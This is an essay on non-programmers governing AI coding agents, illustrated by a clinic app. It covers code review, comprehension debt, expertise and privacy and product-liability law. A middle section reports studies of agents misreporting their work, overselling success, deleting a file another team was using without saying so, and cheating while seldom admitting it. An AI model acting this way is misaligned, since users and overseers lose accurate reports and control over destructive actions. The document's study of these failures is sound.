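| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review helped the weaker writer a good deal, even when that model reviewed its own work, but was useless or harmful for the stronger writer. Claude working alone was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, and cost about half as much per problem. A governor with a small budget may therefore do better to pay for a stronger coding agent before adding a reviewer. Both models are out of date, so the table is not a guide to which company's agent should review which.

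Contest problems are short and precisely stated, unlike the requirements for a clinic app. AI auditors found real flaws in the live apps that Deng and colleagues studied, but also filed thousands of duplicate or unconfirmed reports, which a clinic manager couldn't sort through alone.

She should have the code reviewed by a model at least as capable as the one that built it, preferably from another company, and give the reviewer her specification but not the findings of earlier reviewers. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, reviewers who could see previous conclusions agreed with them. She should also ask for a list of faults instead of a rewritten program, and have all the tests run again after each repair. Running the code provides evidence that neither model's opinion can, though tests written by an AI may contain the same misreading of the specification as the code.

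### When agents misreport their work

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their changes generally matched the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used an automatic score to check 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted with a description). They flagged 1.7 percent as clear mismatches, ranging from 0.4 percent for the agent Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. These rates are approximate because, in a hand-checked sample, the score missed nearly half of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms.

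The researchers also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45 percent, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in 22 percent it left out significant changes.

Project maintainers accepted only 28 percent of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80 percent of the others. They could read the code, so they had a second way to notice a problem. A governor can instead check whether the change touched the kinds of files it should have, which is simpler and is part of Gong and colleagues' score. If the agent reports three new tests but the repository's list of changed files includes no test file, something is wrong. She can also look for an empty change, or a one-line description of a very large one.

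*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, covered 8,600 real coding sessions. In 1.8 percent of the public sessions, an AI judge found severe overselling, meaning the agent gave a seriously misleading picture of its success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that was failing. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The rate in Transluce's own sessions was 0.1 percent, and the gap could reflect different models, tasks or users.

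If the clinic's sessions resembled the public ones and were independent, the manager would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one severe case in 50 sessions (1 − 0.982⁵⁰). At Transluce's rate, the chance would be about 5 percent.

An agent can also cheat by meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. At a clinic, an agent might similarly delete old backups to make room, then truthfully report that it had solved the storage problem.

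The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
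| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates come from set scenarios, so a governor shouldn't expect the same percentages in her own project, but the differences are still large enough to affect her choice of agent. She can't choose by company alone, since Google made both the model at 8.0 percent and the one at 62.8 percent. If she uses a browser-based app builder, she may have to ask which model it runs.

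Asking the agent whether it cheated is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. All five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. The institute treats its cheating rates as minimums because its AI monitor may have missed some violations.

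### What people learn about code an agent wrote

An honest and accurate agent could still leave its user with little understanding of the software. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a website for playing a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files and summarized each change. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

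The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code without being able to look through it.

| Question | Agent group correct | Chatbot group correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
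| How would the website behave if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the first question, so the agent group barely recognized their own programs. You could not tell this from their finished websites. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming built websites as accurate as those of more knowledgeable students, but they understood their own websites less well.

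In the last part of the study, all the students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, colored symbols and a new way to win, using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues think this is because the agent group started with better code but understood less of it, and the two effects canceled out.

The agent's explanations didn't obviously help. The six students who asked it at least once to explain the code averaged 64 percent on the questions, about the same as students who had pasted the task's requirements into the prompt (65 percent). Six students are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that asking for an explanation produces understanding.

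These results apply only partly to governors. The students had more than five years of coding experience on average, and their agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A clinic manager never had the ability to recognize her code, so she can't lose it, and she couldn't attempt the last task without an agent. For governors too, though, a working product probably reveals little about how well its owner understands it.

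The last row of the table is more encouraging. The agent group predicted the effects of a change as well as the others did, and a governor needs to know how her software will behave. However, Balepur and colleagues suspect that these questions may have been too easy. The students also saw a snippet of code with each question, which would mean little to the manager.

The manager can still ask the agent for explanations that she can test. For example, she might ask what happens when a receptionist corrects a patient's email address, and the agent might answer that the patient keeps all her appointments and has to confirm the new address. The manager can try this on staging with an invented patient. If something else happens, either the explanation or the app is wrong. If the prediction holds, she has confirmed it for that case, which tells her more than a fluent description of the login system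 would. She may still miss what the explanation leaves out, as the business professionals in Virk and Liu's study often did.

### Comprehension debt

Poor understanding of a program causes more trouble once someone has to maintain it. Developers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Jason Gorman coined a related term, "comprehension debt", for the future effort of understanding code before anyone can change it safely. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain it. Unlike technical debt, which an engineer can find by inspecting the code, comprehension debt can grow in a well-built program that passes every test, and it may go unnoticed until somebody has to make a change.

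Ahmad analyzed 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish students, who spent eight weeks in teams building software with features such as logins, mood tracking and step counting. Four habits or circumstances added to the debt:

- Students accepted code without understanding it. One found, when a change was needed, that even the simplest syntax was hard to follow.
- They used an AI that couldn't see the rest of the project, so its suggestions didn't fit and needed adjustments the students weren't always able to make.
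- They relied on the AI so much that they stopped working through documentation and errors themselves.
- They failed to notice the AI's mistakes because they lacked the knowledge to check its answers.

The last point resembles the governor's circle, since the people who most need to check the AI are the least able to. Some students reduced the debt by asking the AI to explain code or by rewriting the code until they understood it. The diaries are the students' own accounts, and Ahmad did not measure how large the debt was or what problems it later caused, so the study is better evidence that these patterns exist than of how much they matter.

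A governor can't rewrite the code until she understands it, so her comprehension debt for the code is almost total from the first day. But she can keep track of what the software is supposed to do and why. If she spends a year approving plans without reading them, nobody may remember why parents lose access on a child's twelfth birthday. An agent asked to simplify the app could then remove the rule, and she might agree. Her specification and decision records protect against this as long as she updates them when the app changes.

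### Depending on a supplier

Since the manager can't maintain the code herself, she also depends on the agent's supplier. If the agent is unavailable, the clinic can't make changes, but the live app normally keeps running because the agent isn't part of it. During an outage, an app that sends requests to an AI model while patients use it may also lose the features that depend on the model. Being unable to make changes for an afternoon rarely matters, unless the app is exposing patients' records at the time. The manager should therefore know how to restore the previous version and take the app offline without an agent's help.

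Suppliers also replace and withdraw models. A new model may be better on average but still handle the manager's project differently, perhaps by not following a written rule that the old one followed. Gray Swan's results show how much the behavior of one company's models can vary. When the model changes, the manager can give the new one a small feature to build on staging, deliberately introduce a few faults to check that the tests still catch them, and review the results before assigning it anything that affects patient data.

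A price increase is harder to refuse when no person at the clinic can take over the work. The manager could refuse more easily if she had already tried another company's agent on a copy of the project. She should budget for checking as well as building. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, adding a Claude review to GPT-5.5's work raised the cost from 19 to 44 cents per problem.

Hosting can be the hardest part to move. With some app builders, one company provides the agent, the server, the database and the login service. If that company closes, or locks the clinic's account over a disputed bill, the clinic could lose access to all of these at once. To run the app elsewhere, the clinic would need the database, uploaded files, settings and patient accounts as well as the code. Before real patients start using the app, the manager should ask how to export each of these and whether patients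 would have to set new passwords after a move. She should also store backups with a different company.

### Handing the software over

The manager may leave the clinic one day, or decide that the app has become too important to run without an engineer. Her successor will need more than the code:

- ownership of the domain name, repository, hosting and database accounts, registered to the clinic rather than to the manager's personal email address
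- the specification, the decision records and a list of known problems
- every outside service the app uses, with its purpose, its price and the place where its key is stored
- instructions for releasing a change, reversing it and restoring a backup

The manager can find out whether this is enough by rehearsing the handover. An agent from another company gets a copy of the repository and the documents, but no keys to the live system. It sets up the app on an empty server with invented patient records, then makes one small change. She tests the result with the examples from her specification, as she would on staging. If the agent has a question it can't answer from the documents, she should add the missing information.

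A human engineer who takes over has to learn how the code works, possibly by reading tens of thousands of lines that no person has read. Some engineers may recommend rebuilding the app instead. The specification would then be more useful than the code, because it records what the clinic needs.

### Whether another agent can take over

There is a good case that comprehension debt matters less when an agent can supply the missing understanding within minutes, and that dependence on any one supplier is no worse than a small firm's dependence on its accountant. Agents constantly explain and repair code they have never seen. The healthcare platform's coding agent, for example, began each session with only the code and the project's records, which another company's agent could also read. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude corrected 26 of the 33 programs that GPT-5.5 had gotten wrong.

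This is a convincing answer to the worry that nobody will be able to continue the work, but a less convincing one to whether the work will be right. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the 106 correct programs that Claude had written, and the researchers knew this only because they had reliable tests. Those programs were also short and had no live data that a bad repair could damage. Changing suppliers may also not correct a misreading that both companies' models share.

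Relying on the AI therefore seems tolerable when the manager can switch agents, reverse a bad repair, and recognize a wrong result without the agent's help. A sports club with a public match calendar can easily meet these conditions, since a member will soon notice a wrong kickoff time. At the clinic, a repair could expose patients' records without changing anything on the screen. The clinic's manager would be wise to pay an engineer to learn the app before it breaks, so that someone who knows it can help with repairs.

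## How much technical knowledge the governor needs

If the clinic needs an engineer who knows the app, perhaps an engineer should have been in charge from the start. Some writers hold that building dependable software with AI requires programming expertise. A few people have acted on the opposite belief, that someone who knows the work and follows a disciplined process can manage without it. Laycock, the Thoughtworks executive, takes the middle position that anyone may build software but experienced engineers have to govern it.

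### The case for programming expertise

In *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) concluded that expertise is essential. From 35 online videos of vibe coding, they closely analyzed five, which totaled about eight and a half hours and covered four projects. The programmers only skimmed the code, but they used their knowledge of it whenever something went wrong. When one got a blank screen, he opened the browser's error log and identified the error. He also noticed that the app was trying to connect to the wrong database and corrected a settings file by hand. Another kept rejecting suggestions that relied on nonexistent functions.

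A clinic manager who saw the same blank screen could only describe it to the agent. With today's agents, that may well be enough. One of the four developers worked this way on principle, refusing to fix errors himself.

Sarkar and Drosos themselves give the main reply. None of the videos showed a non-programmer, so they limit their conclusion to people who already have the expertise and write that what non-programmers do may be "an altogether different activity". The videos also date from early 2025. The videos show that experts use their knowledge, but not that success requires it.

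In *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) argues from market evidence. He followed up three startups that had been publicized as successes built with Lovable. One had reported $450,000 in annual recurring revenue after three months, but a later source put its revenue at about $100,000 for six months. Another had stopped mentioning its €1 million target, and the third had been sold quietly. Lovable's chief executive had invested in two of the three.

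This is a good reason to distrust success stories, but many startups miss their early targets no matter who wrote their code, and nothing in the three cases shows that the code was the cause. Some software, such as a clinic's appointment app, also doesn't have to succeed in a market.

### The case for knowing the work

Hardly anyone argues outright that knowledge of the work and a good process are enough. The healthcare operator Ferris and Bonilla describe is the best example of someone relying on those two things, though they don't claim that these are enough.

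The best argument for relying on the governor's domain knowledge comes from a survey of professional programmers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) asked 99 experienced developers where agents help. Of the 17 answers that mentioned business logic or tasks requiring domain knowledge, 15 described agents as unsuitable. If agents are weak there, a governor who knows the domain, including details such as why a 15-year-old may want to see a doctor alone, supplies what they lack. A process of rules and tests then keeps each lesson from getting lost.

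But a process like the operator's mostly preserves lessons that somebody has already learned. Hers had produced no checks for 15 of the 84 items on the outside security lists, although the lists are public. People also don't always apply what they know about their own work to a technical question. The business professionals in Virk and Liu's study, for example, overlooked holidays.

### The case for experts who govern

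Laycock bases her view on questions that come up once a business depends on an app. She asks whether customer data is protected, what happens when an outside service fails, and whether someone else could understand the system in two years. She also asks whether it would pass an audit or handle a thousand times more users, and how the owners would learn of a problem before their customers do. In her experience, nobody raises these questions unless an experienced engineer is involved. She didn't ask them when she built her first apps.

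Her engineers would build the platforms, limits and feedback loops that let other people and agents work safely. She calls it an antipattern for engineers to approve every feature or repair what others have built.

Now that Laycock has written down the six questions, the clinic manager can ask them all and get evidence on some of them. On staging, she can have someone disconnect the email service or simulate a thousand times the usual number of patients, and she can rehearse a handover. She can't judge from such trials whether every route to the patient data is closed, or whether the system would pass an audit. The list therefore replaces part of the engineer's contribution, but not these two judgments, which matter most to a clinic.

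Laycock argues from experience, without data, and her company sells engineering expertise. A tent rental firm that can't appoint an expert to govern its website can still use a platform that experts have made safe and pay for a few hours of advice.

### What experienced developers do with agents

Besides their survey, Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers use agents on tasks of their own choosing between August and October 2025. All participants in both parts had at least three years of professional experience. Eleven of the 13 observed and 65 of the 99 surveyed described their expertise as critical to using agents well.

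The nine developers who let agents write code in their own fields reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code. They watched its decisions and tried the results, much as a governor does. But they still had a general sense, from their other work, of what should make them suspicious. Two stopped the agent from installing outside software they didn't want, and another tracked down a fault with a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs.

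Some of the developers' habits need no knowledge of code. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the group, a typical request covered about two steps. A clinic manager could work in equally small pieces and try the app after each one.

It is less clear how much weight to give the developers' own view of their expertise, since people tend to value skills they took years to acquire. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with 17 experienced users of agents, predicts that its participants' difficulties are worse for people with a less accurate idea of how agents work. That is plausible, but the study included no such people.

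### Similar awareness, different habits

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices who had taken courses or built small projects, and 54 professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
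|---|---|---|---|
| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review it carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run it without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| If an error occurs, I reprompt instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

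Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant, and both effects are modest. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the survey's six statements about code quality. When asked how often they check AI-written code before using it, about 45 percent of professionals answered "always", and about 45 percent of novices answered "often". The only people who answered "never" were non-developers.

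Fawzy and colleagues call this pattern a "perception–action gap", in which people at every level know that the code may be faulty but differ in what they can do about it. They present the gap as a hypothesis because all the answers are self-reported. A professional who reports reviewing code carefully may also have read it, while a non-developer who gives the same answer may have clicked through the pages.

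The groups are a little uncertain, since 25 of the 96 people whom the researchers could match to an earlier answer had put themselves in a different group about four weeks before. Few of the non-developers were governors in the sense used here, since only 16.7 percent used vibe coding for production work. Most used ChatGPT, and only 5.6 percent used Claude.

The group someone belonged to no longer predicted their habits once a further analysis accounted for how long they had used AI coding tools and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and coding without AI. People who coded more without AI checked more often and reprompted less, and people who had used the tools for longer also reprompted less. A governor will gain experience with the tools but probably never code without them, so she can expect only part of this benefit. Reprompting isn't necessarily a bad habit for her, though,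 as it may be her only way to get a fault repaired.

### Directing an agent and judging its work

People can be fairly confident that they can instruct an agent but doubt that they can judge what it produces. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 33 students in a Brazilian university course who had spent a week building applications with agents. Most were close to graduating, and about two-thirds had worked in software development.

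| What students believed they could do | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Write instructions that lead the agent to the result they want | 61% |
| Notice when the agent deviates | 58% |
| Describe in writing what a system must do, with criteria someone can verify | 39% |
| Assess whether the generated code is correct | 36% |

The third row is more worrying for a governor than the last. She can't assess the code anyway, but her role depends on writing requirements that someone can check. Most of these students doubted that they could do this, so a few years of programming evidently don't teach it. Agents had committed 69 percent of the projects' specifications, in one case after a student typed "you can write the spec".

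Driving the agent didn't teach the students much about the resulting code. In 10 of 14 pairs, the partner who had recorded more of the changes felt more ownership of the code, but those partners did not report knowing it significantly better.

The assignment also showed how an agent can satisfy a poorly chosen measure. It required 100,000 lines of code, and the only three teams to reach that number did so with generated material their applications never used. One team added 13 files with 1,000 tests each, none of which tested any part of the application. A governor who asked for "thousands of tests" could get the same thing and think it was what she wanted. She would discover the problem if she had an agent break a feature on purpose and saw that every test still passed.

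Grades give some evidence beyond self-assessment. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) followed 36 graduate students in a data science course for product managers. In a short timed exercise, students with more technical experience did better without AI, but there was no significant gap when students could use it. On homework, where students had AI and plenty of time, technical experience again predicted higher grades, while familiarity with AI and communication skill did not.

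Ma and colleagues also observed that more experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used the AI to improve their plans, while novices used it more to get past immediate problems such as error messages. This may explain why the gap returned when students had time to improve a first attempt. For a governor, maintaining an app for years is more like the homework than the timed exercise.

Ma's result for communication skill is weak because the students rated themselves and most gave high ratings. Thorgeirsson and colleagues measured writing skill and found that it did predict success at vibe coding. Ma's students also used Google's Gemini assistant from early 2025 and had to produce working Python notebooks, which a governor doesn't have to do.

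### An expert who read almost no code

If experts succeed because they can read code, an expert who doesn't read it should lose most of the advantage. The study by Davis and colleagues comes close to testing this. In it, a professor directed Claude for 12 weeks and read almost none of the 420,000 lines of production code.

He was working to meet US rules that required large public institutions to make their digital teaching material accessible by April 2026. Instructors at his university were adapting documents by hand. He began by asking ChatGPT to describe equations and figures, then built a tool for PowerPoint slides, extended it to other formats and put it online for several institutions. The Justice Department later extended the deadline by a year, and he used the time to make the system more robust. It now processes one of his slide decks in about a minute for about a dollar. Development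 cost around $60,000, of which $50,000 was his salary.

He kept 88 field notes on failures, decisions and changes of approach. From these, Davis and colleagues developed a theory of what they call governance conversion, which means turning a recurring failure into a lasting restriction on later work. It has four steps:

1. Agents work so fast that weaknesses in the project soon show up as failures.
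2. The engineer decides whether a failure is an isolated defect or a sign that something is missing from the project.
3. If something is missing, he either changes the design so that the mistake can't happen again or adds a control that catches it.
4. Agents then have fewer ways to go wrong, until faster work exposes a new weakness.

He followed this pattern when he replaced the agents' audits with automatic analyses. In another case, agents kept breaking project rules that nobody had given them for the task. They usually repaired the damage, but this wasted time. The rules already existed, scattered across the project, so he built a program that worked out which files a task would change and gave the agent only the rules for those files. This also avoids having a single rule file that grows until agents overlook parts of it.

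By the end, the tests, checks, documentation and agent tools came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times the size of the product itself. They included 577 checks written for this project and more than 13,000 tests in one programming language alone. The student team also had 13,000 tests, so the test count alone doesn't show which project was under control.

The professor is one of the paper's authors and helped interpret his own work. A second author classified ten of the incidents independently and largely agreed with him, but the paper reports no outside audit of the system and no defect rate. It does show that an expert can direct a large project without reading much code. The professor used his expertise to recognize what a failure meant, though he had probably learned to do that partly by writing some 100,000 lines of code earlier in his career.

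### Which failures only an expert would recognize

The healthcare operator's standard instruction to look for similar problems elsewhere is a simple form of governance conversion. It works well when the same mistake occurs in several places, such as a missing access check on three pages, but less well when failures look unrelated and share a cause in the design.

The table compares failures from the two projects, with a judgment of who could have noticed each and what would prevent it from happening again.

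| Failure | Who could notice it | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents passed accessibility checkers but lost their meaning | Any teacher who used them | New checks based on the accessibility standard, which took expertise |
| Backup monitors gave reassuring reports without establishing that a usable backup existed | Anyone who asked to see a backup restored | Regular test restorations, which a governor can require |
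| A monitor kept "repairing" work that was running normally | Anyone using the disrupted platform | Removing its power to act, which a governor can order |
| Audits by agents became expensive and inconsistent as the code grew | Anyone comparing the bills and reports | Describing the architecture so that a program could check it, which took expertise |
| A security weakness that nobody has exploited yet | Probably only an expert or an outside tester | Depends on the weakness |

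A governor could therefore notice most of these failures. She needs an expert for the ones that show no symptoms and the ones whose symptoms she can see but not explain. Someone who knew nothing about software architecture would probably have responded to the inconsistent audits by ordering more.

An agent might supply the missing diagnosis. According to Davis and colleagues, Claude did not suggest such remedies at first but began proposing plausible ones once the project contained enough examples. A governor who starts with an empty project would then get the least help early on, when the basic design is taking shape. After each serious failure, she can still ask the agent whether it is a single mistake or a sign that something is missing, and what would make that kind of failure impossible. If it recurs after the repair, she should ask an engineer the same questions.

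She also needs the power to act on the answer. Davis and colleagues expect that people who can request only local repairs will see the same failures again. The operator could change her whole workflow, but a clinic manager using a closed app builder may be unable to add a check or restrict a permission even if she knows she needs to.

### The missing experiment

None of this shows how much worse, if at all, a non-programmer would do in the same job. A search in December 2026 found no experiment comparing governors with and without programming skill on the same production system. Davis and colleagues say it is an open question whether non-experts could match their result.

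The closest experiments, by Thorgeirsson et al. and Balepur et al., used students and small programs. Neither covered what happened once the software was in use, when a forgotten access rule or a bad backup would matter.

A better experiment would have both groups build apps for the same clinic, with the same agent and budget, using invented patients. Over several months, the researchers would add new requirements, cause a few failures and have outsiders attack the apps. The experiment should also include a group of non-programmers who could consult an engineer for a few hours, since many small firms could afford that.

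### What to know, what to learn and what to bring in

Until someone runs that experiment, any list of what a governor must know is a judgment based on cases and nearby studies. Before real customers use the software, she should know:

- the work itself, including who may see what, which mistakes would hurt someone, and the exceptions that staff deal with every week
- how to state a requirement with an example that the software could fail
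- that an agent may ignore a written rule but can't use a permission it doesn't have
- that a page can look right while strangers can read the data behind it
- how to restore the previous version, get a backup restored and take the software offline

She doesn't need to code for any of this, and an engineer could explain the last three points in an afternoon. Writing requirements takes more practice, as the students' doubts suggest.

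She can learn other things on the job, provided that she makes her early mistakes on staging:

- how much to delegate at once and what background to give the agent
- enough vocabulary to follow a diagram and ask what each connection is for
- how to find out what a check observed and whether it ran
- how to turn a failure into a test, and then confirm that the test can fail

Ma and colleagues found that students wrote better prompts after a 90-minute demonstration and more time on the tasks, but they think learning to evaluate results probably requires guided practice and feedback. A governor could get some of that practice and feedback by having an engineer go through one release with her and point out what she missed.

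For a system like the clinic's, she should bring in someone else to:

- read the access rules and attempt everything the specification forbids, before real data goes in and after major changes
- review the architecture while it is still cheap to change
- diagnose failures that return after a repair, or that the agents explain in contradictory ways

A sports club with a public match calendar can do without most of this outside help. The clinic needs it, but a few days of an engineer's time each year may be enough. If the manager calls the engineer before every release, the clinic is in practice using the arrangement Laycock recommends, and it should give the engineer the authority to stop a release.

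## Who answers for the software when it fails

An engineer who can stop a release shares responsibility for it. Most small clinics have no such engineer, so after a failure people will expect the manager who approved the release to answer for it. Suppose the agent left an access check out of the clinic app, and a stranger has downloaded every appointment and the receptionists' private notes. One note mentions Luis's treatment for alcohol dependence, and it has reached his employer.

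Luis may want compensation. The clinic's director will want to know who let this happen, and the manager may wonder if it was her fault. These concerns involve legal liability, accountability inside an organization, and blame, which can fall on different people. The clinic may have to pay even if nobody there was to blame, and the manager may lose her job without owing Luis anything.

*Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, a blog post by widal, recounts a case that the Swiss developer Tobias Brunner made public. After watching a video about building software with AI, someone used a coding agent to build a patient management system and put it on the open internet with all their patients' data. The database had no access control, and within 30 minutes Brunner could read and change every record. The app also sent recordings of appointments to two AI services for summaries. In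 widal's view, vibe coding "democratizes liability" because people who could never have built such a system before can now be responsible for one.

### Privacy law after the leak

The clinic in the example is in Chicago. According to MEV's *Vibe-Coded Healthcare Apps*, a software vendor's guide, the US health-privacy law HIPAA treats a clinic as a "covered entity" if it provides care and bills payers electronically. A company that builds or runs software using patient data on the clinic's behalf is its "business associate" and has its own duties.

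These roles depend on what someone does with the data, not on who wrote the code. The company that hosts the patient database is a business associate, and so is a self-employed governor who runs the app for the clinic. A manager on the clinic's staff is part of the covered entity. The model company becomes a business associate only if patient data reaches it, for instance when the manager pastes a record into a prompt to investigate a fault.

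HIPAA requires a contract with each business associate before the associate handles the data. After a leak, the clinic must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering it. The government can fine the clinic, but HIPAA gives Luis no right to sue, so he would need a claim under state law, such as negligence.

If the clinic were in Dublin, it would fall under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which places most duties on the "controller". *Ten-step practical AI guidance*, from Guernsey's data protection regulator, the ODPA, uses the same roles and describes the controller as whoever decides what data is used and why. A "processor" handles data only on someone else's instructions. The clinic would be the controller, and the hosting company would normally be a processor. The manager would be the controller herself only if she owned the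 clinic as a sole trader.

The coding agent can't be either. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance that treats an AI agent as a technical means of processing data, however autonomously it works, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The controller must also design and document how data flows through such a system (Iglesias, 2026, *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*). The guidance covers agents that handle personal data themselves. A coding agent that works only with invented patient data doesn't, which is another reason to keep real patient data away from it.

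The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. The Dublin clinic would have to report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to tell the patients if the risk to them was high. Luis could claim compensation for distress as well as for lost money. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear that leaked data will be misused can count as damage, and that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate.

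This is difficult for a governor to prove. The agent's statement that the login is secure would probably be weak evidence, while a report from an outside tester who had tried everything the specification forbids would be much stronger.

### When the app counts as a defective product

EU product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm its defective products cause, even if it was not careless. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet.

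A governor's firm can be a manufacturer without writing any code. The definition includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured" and anyone who develops a product for their own use. A firm that offers its app for free still counts if it does so in the course of a commercial activity. The clinic would therefore probably be the manufacturer of its app, although no court has yet applied the new definition to a case like this.

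Luis might still get nothing from this law, because a privacy infringement does not by itself create liability under the directive. He would have a claim if the leak had caused him a medically recognized psychological injury. The directive fits other failures better. Suppose the app shows a Dublin patient's 10:00 phone consultation as 11:00 because it wrongly uses Paris time. She misses the call, and her untreated infection puts her in hospital. She would have to prove that the app was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone at the clinic had been careless.

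The clinic could not defend itself by saying that the manager doesn't understand code. A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, but what the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. A programmer could have found the time zone error. Calling the app "experimental" wouldn't make it safe, and the clinic couldn't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured patient.

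Poor records could weaken the clinic's defence. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the clinic to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the clinic fails to do so, the court must presume that the app was defective unless the clinic proves otherwise.

The patient could also claim against the maker of a defective component, such as a ready-made login service. But the maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the clinic's app or from the clinic's instructions, so the company behind a building platform might blame the manager's prompts. A claim against the model company looks harder still. Its AI system is a product, but the coding agent isn't part of the live app, and under the directive's preamble "the mere source code of software" is not a product. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers code that an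 agent writes to order.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) made the start a day earlier. Older apps remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified app counts as a new product. An old app could therefore come under the new law if the manager has the agent add a feature that advises patients whether they can postpone a treatment, because the feature changes the app's purpose and creates a new hazard.

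EU countries also have to write the directive into national law. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had draft laws, and Ireland had taken initial steps but hadn't published a draft. If Ireland is late, a patient in Dublin generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private clinic. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts haven't settled when software counts as a product.

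### Security duties for apps that people install

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software on the market. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines "manufacturer" to include a firm that has others develop software and markets it under its own name, even for free. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a firm that assembles bought-in components into a new product under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product.

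The act doesn't cover everything a governor might build. The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026 (CMS, *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, 2026). Addleshaw Goddard reports that the act covers an app people download to their phones, but generally not a web application they use only through a browser.

The clinic's app runs in a browser, so the act probably doesn't cover it. But if patients ask for a phone app, the manager can ask the agent to build one and might have it the same day. The clinic may then have become a manufacturer with legal security duties, and she would see no warning of this on the screen.

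Some of these duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a more detailed notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix being available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the detailed notification for an incident

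From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also assess the security risks of a product and design it to meet the act's essential requirements. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the design rules but not from reporting.

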